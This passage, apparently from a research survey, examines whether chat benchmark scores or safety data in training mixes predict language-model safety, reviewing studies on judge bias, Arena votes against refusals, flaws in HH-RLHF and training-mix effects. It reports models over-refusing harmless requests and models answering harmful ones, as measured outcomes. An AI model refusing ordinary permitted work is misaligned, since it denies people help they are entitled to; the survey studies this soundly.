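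3. Whether ordinary training disturbs safety. The scope defence works best if a method meant to improve chat or mathematics leaves refusals roughly as they were, because readers can then rely on tests of the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) takes the opposite position in its title, and Latif and colleagues found that unsafe rates rose and fell between the training stages of Olmo 3.

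## Whether a chat score already says something about safety

In experiments from 2024 and 2025, a higher chat score sometimes came with a safer model, sometimes with no change in safety, and sometimes with a much less safe model. The experiments give little support to the idea that chat scores indicate safety, whether directly, because the benchmarks include harmful requests and reward good handling of them, or indirectly, because better assistants tend to be safer.

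### What the benchmark makers leave out

The main chat benchmarks were never presented as safety tests. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their MT-Bench paper "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety", although they considered harmlessness crucial for a chat assistant. Chiang and colleagues likewise wrote that their Chatbot Arena study looks at helpfulness and overlooks safety.

AlpacaEval's developers are the most direct, stating on their leaderboard page that AlpacaEval "does not evaluate the safety of any of the models". In the software's documentation, they list "Lack of safety evaluation" as a limitation and advise against relying on the benchmark to decide whether to release a model. They add that the small gap they saw between ChatGPT and the best open models didn't mean the open models were ready to deploy. The judge only picks the answer it prefers, even for the prompts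 taken from HH-RLHF, whose inclusion might suggest that the benchmark covers safety.

Zheng and colleagues expected that others could measure harmlessness with the same method by changing the judge's instructions. Many safety benchmarks now work roughly this way, though the judges need checking. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judge models rated the same answer inconsistently after a paraphrase or a translation.

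Chatbot Arena differs from the other benchmarks because some of its visitors type harmful requests. Chiang and colleagues report that an OpenAI moderation tool flagged 3% of all requests as unsafe. Votes on those requests count towards a model's score, and their effect depends on whether voters prefer a refusal or an answer.

### What judge models reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested what goes into a judge model's overall preference. They changed the judge's instructions in Arena-Hard so that it chose the better answer on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, as well as overall, without being told how to weight the criteria. They calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, using Pearson's correlation, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The table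 shows averages for four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style predicted the overall score almost perfectly with every judge. Safety followed the overall score less closely, and the judges differed more on safety than on any other criterion.

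There are three reasons to discount the correlation of 0.73 as evidence that a chat score reflects safety. The judge gave all its verdicts under one set of instructions, so an answer that seemed good overall could also have been judged safer. Most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so a few unusual models could have produced much of the correlation. And the prompts came from Arena-Hard, which selects for difficulty rather than danger. The judge was mostly deciding which of two answers to an ordinary question seemed safer, which is little evidence of how either model would respond to a request for help with a crime.

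In a second experiment, the researchers damaged their highest-scoring model's answers in specific ways and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each answer, such as by replacing "always" with "never". For the other versions, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. It also served as the judge.

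| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model's score of 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained a serious error, and to less than 2 if every answer was sarcastic. Few users would penalize sarcasm so much more than serious errors. But none of the changes made an answer harmful, and the instructions for the sarcastic version ruled out anything offensive. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can overlook a serious fault in a well-presented answer, but it doesn't measure how the judge would score dangerous advice.

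Two further results suggest that judges respond more to presentation than to subject matter. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking hardly changed. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena scores but only at 0.40 with scores on HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. AlpacaEval's developers had also noticed that their own judges gave more weight to an answer's style than to its content.

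### Chat scores and safety before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues also tested safety separately, without a preference judge. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained by SFT on a different dataset, and tested each before and after DPO. For DPO, all three used UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-rated dataset from Zephyr's recipe.

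| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard before | Arena-Hard after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 | 12.4 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 40.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 13.8 | 47.9 | 48.5 |

Safety didn't fall for any of the three models when their Arena-Hard scores rose, which suggests that chat quality and safety aren't in direct competition. Magpie gained 22.8 points on Arena-Hard and 5.0 on safety, Tülu gained 8.1 and 0.4, and UltraChat gained 4.6 and 0.6. Each safety score has a margin of error of 0.3 points, so Tülu's safety gain could be chance. DPO did reduce world knowledge for all three models, by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

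A reader could have guessed little about safety from the chat scores. Tülu's chat gain was nearly twice UltraChat's, but its safety gain was, if anything, smaller. Chat scores are an even less reliable guide to safety when comparing different models. Magpie after DPO had by far the highest Arena-Hard score, at 40.8, but was less safe than Tülu before DPO, which had the lowest, at 4.3.

The relationship across all six models can be put into one number. If $a_i$ is a model's Arena-Hard score, $s_i$ is its safety score, and a bar marks an average, Pearson's correlation is

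$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

For the six pairs in the table, $r$ is about −0.18. With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.8 in either direction would be clearly different from zero. A moderate relationship is still possible, but these data don't establish one that would justify skipping a safety test.

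Across the SFT datasets that Feuer and colleagues compared, size alone accounted for 76% of the variation in average safety scores but only 28% in Arena-Hard chat scores. A team that picked its SFT data by Arena-Hard score could easily have passed over the larger datasets, which tended to make models safer.

Feuer and colleagues studied only Arena-Hard in this way, and they caution against assuming that every benchmark with a judge model behaves like it. They also used one preference dataset for all three models, and a different dataset can change the result completely.

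### What happened when a model learned from Arena votes

The clearest warning comes from an experiment that used Arena votes as training data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, separately with each of 14 preference datasets. Every run started from the same SFT model, so differences between the results come mainly from the data. If Arena voters favored safe answers, a model trained on their votes should have stayed about as safe or become safer.

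The table shows the starting model and seven of the 14 results. The instruction-following score is the average of IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, and both versions of AlpacaEval. The safety score is the average of XSTest and ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text about groups of people.

| Preference data | Comparisons | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
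| None (starting model) | – | 44.2 | 91.8 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 60,908 | 52.8 | 91.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 50.7 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 47.8 | 93.1 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 45.6 | 90.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 45.4 | 93.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 44.6 | 92.6 |

Training on the 2024 Arena votes raised instruction following by 6.5 points and lowered safety by 33.7 points. UltraFeedback raised instruction following by 8.6 points and did not change safety. A developer who measured only instruction following would have considered both experiments successful. HH-RLHF, whose labels include some that favor refusals, raised safety slightly but improved instruction following much less.

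Something specific to the Arena data probably caused the damage, rather than a general tendency for models to refuse less often after further training on data without safety examples. Safety stayed between 89.5 and 93.1 with all 12 of the datasets that didn't come from the Arena. These include PRM800k, which consists of mathematics solutions, and two sets of 500,000 comparisons taken from the web. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the Arena's volunteers "generally prefer more toxic completions".

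The choice of algorithm made some difference. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which does reinforcement learning against a reward model. With the 2023 Arena data, safety fell to 79.4 under PPO and to 67.3 under DPO. They didn't report a PPO result for the 2024 data, where the fall under DPO was larger. Across the five datasets they tried with both algorithms, safety scores averaged 2.3 points higher under PPO. That advantage came almost entirely from the Arena data, since the two algorithms were within 0.7 points of each other on each of the other four datasets.

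The safety score is a weak point of the study. It averages only two benchmarks, so a fall of 33.7 points could mean that both fell by about 34 or that one fell by 67 and the other not at all. It matters which one fell, because a lower ToxiGen score would mean more hateful text, while a lower XSTest score could come from answering dangerous questions, refusing innocent ones, or both. Neither benchmark tests resistance to jailbreaks. The experiment also used only one older 13-billion-parameter model, so the size of the fall may differ in newer models.

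### How Arena voters rate refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) offers another explanation for the damage, based on the votes themselves. Pasch examined 49,938 Arena comparisons in which a user asked one question and voted on two answers. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest, with 88% accuracy. The classifier separates ethical refusals, where the model cites harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, where it cites a limitation such as no access to current prices.

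Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all answers. They won 8% of their comparisons, lost 51% and tied 41%, whereas ordinary answers won 36%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. Technical refusals won 16% overall and 13% against ordinary answers, so voters seem to object more when a model declines on ethical grounds than when it is unable to help.

Much of this penalty is probably deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, and these included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters who mark down such refusals are penalizing the same behavior that an over-refusal test measures.

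The 796 ethical refusals of flagged prompts are more important evidence. They won 11% of their comparisons, lost 43% and tied the rest. Refusals did better when the moderation tool had flagged the request as illicit, but even then they won only 15% and lost 34%. A flag is only a rough sign of danger, so some of these refusals may have been needless too. Still, voters did not reward refusing, even on the requests where a refusal is most likely to be right.

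Training on such votes would teach a model to refuse less. DPO learns from pairs with a winner and a loser, so ties drop out. Of the votes on flagged prompts that had a winner, about 80% went against the refusal. If Ivison and colleagues' Arena data had a similar pattern, about four out of five such pairs would have pushed the model away from refusing. This is an inference, since Pasch didn't train any models, but it can explain a lower safety score without assuming that voters like toxic language.

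Although refusals do badly in individual votes, they are too rare to affect a model's place on the leaderboard much. Counting a tie as half a win, refusals of flagged prompts score 33.5% and ordinary answers 51.5%. If 3% of requests are unsafe and a model refuses every one of them, its overall win rate falls by roughly

$$0.03 \times (0.515 - 0.335) \approx 0.005.$$

Half a percentage point equals about four points on the Arena's scale, which is less than the typical error of 6.3 points in a score based on 3,000 votes. Two otherwise identical models, one that refuses every flagged request and one that answers them all, could therefore rank next to each other in either order.

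Two equally safe models can also earn different chat scores because they word their refusals differently. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more often, by about nine percentage points for each standard deviation in length, and that refusals engaging with the user's question did a little better.

Pasch warns that Arena users choose to take part and may not represent the wider public. Chiang and colleagues likewise expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, some of whom may type a dangerous request just to see what happens.

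### How judge models rate refusals

Most open recipes report AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, so the votes of Arena users are only part of the evidence. In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to pick the better answer in each of the same pairs. The models called ties far less often than people did, which inflates their win rates, so the last two columns of the table leave ties out.

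| Who judged | Ethical refusals: won, lost, tied | Ethical refusals' wins, ignoring ties | Ordinary answers' wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8%, 51%, 41% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 31%, 50%, 19% | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27%, 58%, 15% | 32% | 52% |

Both judges penalized ethical refusals less than users did. After adjusting for length and a few other features, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama 3 and 12 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o penalized technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama 3 penalized them more. Pasch suspects that the judges' own safety training taught them to rate ethical refusals more favorably, though he could not observe that training.

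This leniency fits the results of Ivison and colleagues, who found that training on GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback preserved safety, while training on Arena users' labels reduced it. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the choice of judge can't explain the whole difference.

AlpacaEval penalizes a safer model less than the Arena would, which weakens the claim that these benchmarks punish safety. But the judges still preferred the other answer over the refusal more often than not, and Pasch's comparison doesn't separate sensible refusals from needless ones. A judge that rates refusals favorably in general could overrate a model that refuses harmless requests, and a high score would then hide over-refusal.

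People's own sense of what is appropriate may not be a much better guide. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with about 480 participants, reports that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the answer, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%. So people who reject harmful requests in principle may still rate a refusal poorly when they see one.

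### What the newer studies add

The most recent work studies what people do after a refusal instead of how they vote. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched two public collections of chat logs for such cases and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. This comes closer to showing cause and effect than Pasch's comparisons, because the requests are almost the same and chance largely decides which of them the model refuses.

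The logs covered 15 models, some in more than one set of conversations, and gave 13 estimates precise enough to use. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and the estimate for GPT-4.1 mini was almost exactly zero. Users' dislike of refusals therefore depends on both the model and who is using it.

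Whether a user continues a conversation is also an ambiguous sign. Kireyev traced one apparently positive effect, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, to users who kept retrying a request the model had refused. A user who leaves after a refusal may be annoyed or may have accepted the answer.

People can also prefer a worse answer to none when the refusal has nothing to do with harmful requests. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with a model's admission that it couldn't answer. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

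*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) still lists safety among the qualities that preference leaderboards only weakly constrain, but it relies on earlier studies for this. No one appears to have repeated Feuer and colleagues' or Ivison and colleagues' experiments on the models of late 2026. Even Kireyev's new analysis uses logs from older models. Today's judges may be better at detecting errors and harm, and today's refusals may be less clumsy than the ones Arena users rejected in 2023.

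However, better judges would not fix the choice of prompts. A useful repetition would measure the unsafe rate and over-refusal rate of a few dozen current open models, then check how well AlpacaEval or Arena scores predict both rates among models of similar capability. *RSI Arena* is a small start, with both human votes and StrongREJECT scores for its ten models.

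## Whether safety data in the training mix can stand in for a safety test

The safety data in a model's training mix is a poor guide to how safely the model behaves. Such data usually makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but how many more it refuses, and how many harmless requests it also refuses, varies widely between experiments. A team with no safety result can still cite its training data, and may feel that including a dataset such as HH-RLHF, whose second H stands for "harmless", is enough.

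### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built the dataset. Paid workers in the United States held open-ended text conversations with a language model, usually with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the model generated two replies, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

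Workers did a different task for each of the dataset's two parts. For the helpfulness part, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The dataset then marks the other reply as preferred. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes the same task, adds that workers chose subjects they felt comfortable with. The range of harms therefore depends on what at most a few hundred people thought to ask.

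Anthropic deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined, hoping that many people's intuitions would produce more varied data than fixed definitions would. The researchers chose workers by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring whether they agreed on labels. When the researchers later labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They call this agreement poor but suspect the sample was unusually hard.

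Collection went through three stages, with better models at each one.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Almost all the harmlessness comparisons come from the weakest model. In the notes published with the data, Anthropic says it collected them only from its base models and intends the data for research, especially research that can make models less harmful.

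### What Anthropic's researchers found when they trained on it

Bai and colleagues had workers compare the finished assistants rather than treating the data as proof of safety. The assistants trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were much less harmful than those trained only for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues also found that many early versions of their model gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. They traced this to a problem nobody had noticed in how they had collected the harmlessness data. A model can score very well on provocative prompts by saying that it can't answer, which is far easier to learn than being helpful. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.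 But workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of a good response later in a difficult conversation, and a model could learn from it only what to avoid.

They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also advised anyone collecting similar data to have workers choose the better reply.

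The proportions of the mix also affected the reward model. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, usually favoring the wrong answer. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. When they gave harmlessness errors ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest.

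Anthropic changed its method within the year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) confirms that an assistant trained only for helpfulness was more helpful and more harmful than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It then introduces a way to train an assistant without human labels for harm, and reports that workers preferred this assistant to those trained on the earlier human data.

### What the preferred answers contain

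Chehbouni and colleagues checked whether the answers marked as harmless really are. They read a random 10% of the harmlessness part, about 4,200 conversations, and sorted the preferred answers into three groups.

| Preferred answer | What it does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to respond properly, for example with nonsense, a repeated question or a request for more information | 44.5% |
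| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority group | 43.7% |

Only 11.8% of the preferred answers are the kind of refusal that a developer would expect from a harmlessness dataset. The sample is large enough that chance could move that share by only about one percentage point. Labeling errors are a bigger concern, because the researchers did all the labeling themselves and only one person read each conversation. A second reader would surely have classified some answers differently, but disagreements over borderline cases seem unlikely to turn 11.8% into a majority.

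Some of the prompts aren't harmful. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes. The dataset weights both kinds equally and doesn't label severity.

Most of this happens because both replies in a pair can be bad. If both help with a burglary, a worker who always correctly marks the more harmful reply still leaves the less detailed one labeled "harmless". Chehbouni and colleagues call this the "illusion of choice".

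A rough model shows how bad the replies must have been. Let $h$ be the chance that any one reply is harmful and $a$ the chance that it is acceptable, and assume that the two replies are independent. A harmful reply becomes the preferred one only if both are harmful, and an acceptable one does so if at least one is acceptable:

$$P(\text{preferred is harmful}) = h^2, \qquad P(\text{preferred is acceptable}) = 1-(1-a)^2.$$

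Setting these to 43.7% and 11.8% gives $h \approx 0.66$ and $a \approx 0.06$. A model that gives harmful replies about two-thirds of the time and good refusals about 6% of the time would produce the audit's figures even with perfect workers. Two replies to the same prompt usually resemble each other, so the true rate of harmful replies was probably somewhat lower.

The flaw matters more for SFT than for DPO. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, including the 43.7% that are harmful. DPO uses both answers in a pair, so it still moves the model away from the worse one, even if neither is a refusal.

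### Three small models trained on the data

To measure the effect on behavior, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of the dataset. One had only the helpfulness part, one was the full dataset, and one left out every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They gave each model one round of SFT on the preferred answers and two rounds of DPO. They then generated 25 answers to each XSTest prompt and searched them for phrases typical of refusals.

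| Model | Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 large | Without identity terms | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
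| OPT 2.7B | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 59.3% | 21.4% |

The harmlessness data had an effect, since models trained without it refused almost nothing. But GPT-2 large trained with it still failed to refuse 39% of the unsafe prompts, and it also refused a third of the safe ones. A developer who assumed that the data had worked, without testing the model, would have missed both problems.

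Even the 61% figure is generous. After full training, 20% of GPT-2 large's answers contained the word "sorry", and many of these were apologies for not understanding the question. This is expected, since nearly half of the preferred "harmless" answers in the dataset are failures to respond. Searching for refusal phrases can't distinguish a model that recognizes a dangerous request from one that has learned to say it doesn't understand.

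Refusals also depended on who a question was about. The researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and rewrote each with all 50 identity terms. On the safe versions, GPT-2 large refused 92% of prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". An imbalance in the training data may explain this, since "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part, where workers were trying to provoke slurs, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part. Removing conversations with identity terms lowered refusals for almost all the groups, which supports that explanation. But it also removed safety data, and the filtered models refused fewer unsafe prompts too, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker safety training overall.

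Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately chose old models because a newer one might already have learned to refuse from earlier training, making it impossible to tell which refusals came from HH-RLHF. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that this data can produce needless and uneven refusals, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect would be in a current recipe. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. HH-RLHF raised the average safety score of Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model by about one point, from an already high level.

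### Effects on bias, truthfulness and privacy

Refusals are only one part of safety. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) tested four models before and after SFT, and again after either DPO or PPO. The models were Llama 7B and three sizes of Pythia, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their training data was a subset of HH-RLHF with about 100,000 comparisons, known as the static subset. It may have fewer harmlessness pairs than the full dataset, because Bai and colleagues count about 140,000 comparisons in the static data, of which 96,000 are about helpfulness. It probably has some, since the examples that Li and colleagues print include a question about how to steal someone's identity.

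The table gives average changes across the four models and both algorithms.

| Aspect | How the researchers tested it | Result | Main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Completing about 1,200 openings likely to draw toxic text | No clear change | Slight rise in SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypes | Asking whether the model agrees with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Asking whether 983 wrongful acts are against morality | Missed cases down 31% | SFT, then DPO or PPO |
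| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | Accuracy down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | Telling the model a secret, then asking for it | Leaks up 12% | DPO or PPO |

Only machine ethics improved, with missed cases falling from 56.8% to 38.3% under PPO and 40.3% under DPO. That gain may be less reassuring than it looks, because every act in the test was wrong, so the correct answer was always "yes, this is against morality." On the stereotype test, "yes, I agree" was always an error. A model that simply became more likely to say yes would do better on ethics and worse on stereotypes, which is what Li and colleagues found. They suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they don't apply this explanation to the ethics result.

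The toxicity result is consistent with the audit. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT therefore trained the models on some toxic text, and the comparison between answers in DPO or PPO then pushed them away from the worst of it. The classifier detects offensive language, so it would rate politely worded instructions for a crime as harmless, which is one reason 5.7% is so much lower than the audit's 43.7%.

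None of the five tests measures whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the study can't show whether the unsafe rate fell. It does show that data collected to make models helpful and harmless can make them worse in ways that a developer testing for helpfulness and harmlessness wouldn't think to check.

### Tracing a change back to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which training examples caused each change. The obvious way is to remove an example, train again and see what happens, but doing this for 100,000 examples would cost far too much. They estimated the answer with an influence function instead:

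$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test example and $L$ is the training loss. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on a training example changes as the model's parameters change, and $\nabla L(z')$ does the same for the test example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction and corrects for this. The procedure has four steps:

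1. For each test prompt, pair the model's answer from before a training stage with its answer from after.
2. Estimate how much each training example pushed the model from the old answer towards the new one. $H$ is far too large to invert for a model with billions of parameters, so the researchers used an approximation called DataInf. For PPO, they used the reward model's loss.
3. Reverse the sign, so that a positive score means that the example contributed to the change, and divide by the largest score.
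4. Average the scores over all the training examples.

The averages were small, at most about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. A low average usually means that a few examples caused most of the change. When the researchers picked out examples that looked damaging to a human reader, the estimates mostly matched that judgment.

One proposed use of the scores is to find and remove harmful examples. Because the scores are approximations, the natural check would be to retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples. The more important limit for a developer deciding whether to skip a safety test is that the method needs a trained model and its answers to test prompts, so it can explain a change in behavior only after a test has revealed one.

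### How little safety data remains in a large mix

Developers rarely train on HH-RLHF alone. Chehbouni and colleagues' counts imply 42,537 harmlessness pairs out of 160,800. Suppose a team adds the whole dataset to other preference data, for a total of 800,000 pairs. HH-RLHF is then a fifth of the mix, but its harmlessness pairs make up only

$$\frac{42{,}537}{800{,}000} \approx 5.3\%.$$

If the audit's shares hold for the whole harmlessness part, the preferred answer is an acceptable refusal in about 5,000 of its pairs, or 0.6% of the mix, and a harmful answer in another 18,600. Each training step of 64 pairs includes about three harmlessness pairs, and an acceptable refusal is the preferred answer only once every two or three steps. A team that uses only the helpfulness part, as Dong and colleagues probably did, has no harmlessness pairs.

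These shares don't show whether the safety training works. A few thousand clear examples might be enough, and the other 99% of the mix might preserve or cancel their effect.

### What happens when developers change the amount

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models trained on different amounts of safety data, and more data usually helped at first. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. Models trained on 1,000 examples resisted harmful requests far better than those trained on 100, and over-refusal rose only slightly. By this measure, the 5,000 acceptable refusals in the example above could be plenty.

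The other examples in the mix had a larger effect on over-refusal. Without harmless examples, only 1.3% to 2.0% of attacks on the same study's models succeeded, but the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding harmless examples cut over-refusal sharply, while the attack success rate rose to between 4.0% and 7.3%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested a grid of combinations and got the best balance from 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples aimed at over-refusal.

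*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) gives the opposite advice. It mixed safety preference data with general preference data in different proportions and found that models trained with more general data were easier to attack at every model size. It recommends leaving the general data out. Both results can be true because the mix that looks best depends on the test, and this experiment measured successful attacks but not over-refusal.

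A simple rule about proportions doesn't predict over-refusal reliably either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers expanded its safety set to 1,539 refusals without adding general data. The general share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, which suggested that the proportion was the cause. The developers then ran a cleaner experiment, keeping the refusals fixed and raising the general share from 10% to 60% in six training runs. The five over-refusal rates they list, in order of rising general share, are 9.2%, 5.4%, 14.1%, 21.2% and 9.2%. With 184 test prompts, chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the gap between 5.4% and 21.2%, but variation between training runs might, since each proportion had only one run. Either way, nobody could have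 predicted those rates from the recipe.

More safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while training three open models on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests, as in the other studies. But when the safety examples came from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, a larger share of answers labeled safe made the models easier to attack. The likely reason is noisy labels, the main fault Chehbouni and colleagues also found in HH-RLHF.

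The wording of the answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on bare refusals, on explanations of why a request is harmful, and on both together, with safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. Models trained on explanations alone had fewer false refusals at every set size. Bai and colleagues made a similar suggestion four years earlier with their "hostage negotiator".

Training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request can change how it responds to other requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful political requests, using only political data. One version's unsafe rate on other kinds of harm fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Someone who read only the training data would probably have expected the model to become more cautious about politics and otherwise stay the same.

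### The same data with a different training method

Even a complete description of the data leaves out how the developers trained on it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) varied the training method but kept the same starting model, a version of Llama 7B, and the same mix of about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each safety pair had one safe and one unsafe answer, so this data didn't have HH-RLHF's problem of pairs with two bad answers.

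They tested DPO, PPO, and two alternatives to DPO called KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from answers labeled simply as good or bad, and ORPO combines preference training with SFT. They also tried "best of 16", which generates 16 answers from the unchanged model and uses PPO's reward model to choose one. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer helped with a harmful request, and its safety judgments matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version answered when there was little randomness in its choice of words.

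| Method | Same source as the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

All four trained models look reasonably safe on prompts from the same source as the training data. Their unsafe response rates are below 8%, and ORPO and PPO differ by little more than a percentage point. On DataAdvisor, which was not used in training, ORPO's model answered half of the harmful requests and PPO's almost none. A developer therefore needs to test with unfamiliar prompts as well as ones that resemble the training data.

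The "best of 16" row bears directly on *RLHF Workflow*, which gives a safety score only for its reward model. Janiak and colleagues used one reward model in two ways. Using it for PPO training produced a model that answered 0.4% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model left the rate at 88.1%, probably because most prompts had no safe answer among the 16. Dong and colleagues' method, DPO on answers ranked by a reward model, lies between the two, so their reward model's safety score of 87.8% is compatible with either outcome. Janiak and colleagues used an old model with no earlier safety training, so the gaps may be smaller with a newer one.

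### What the data can predict

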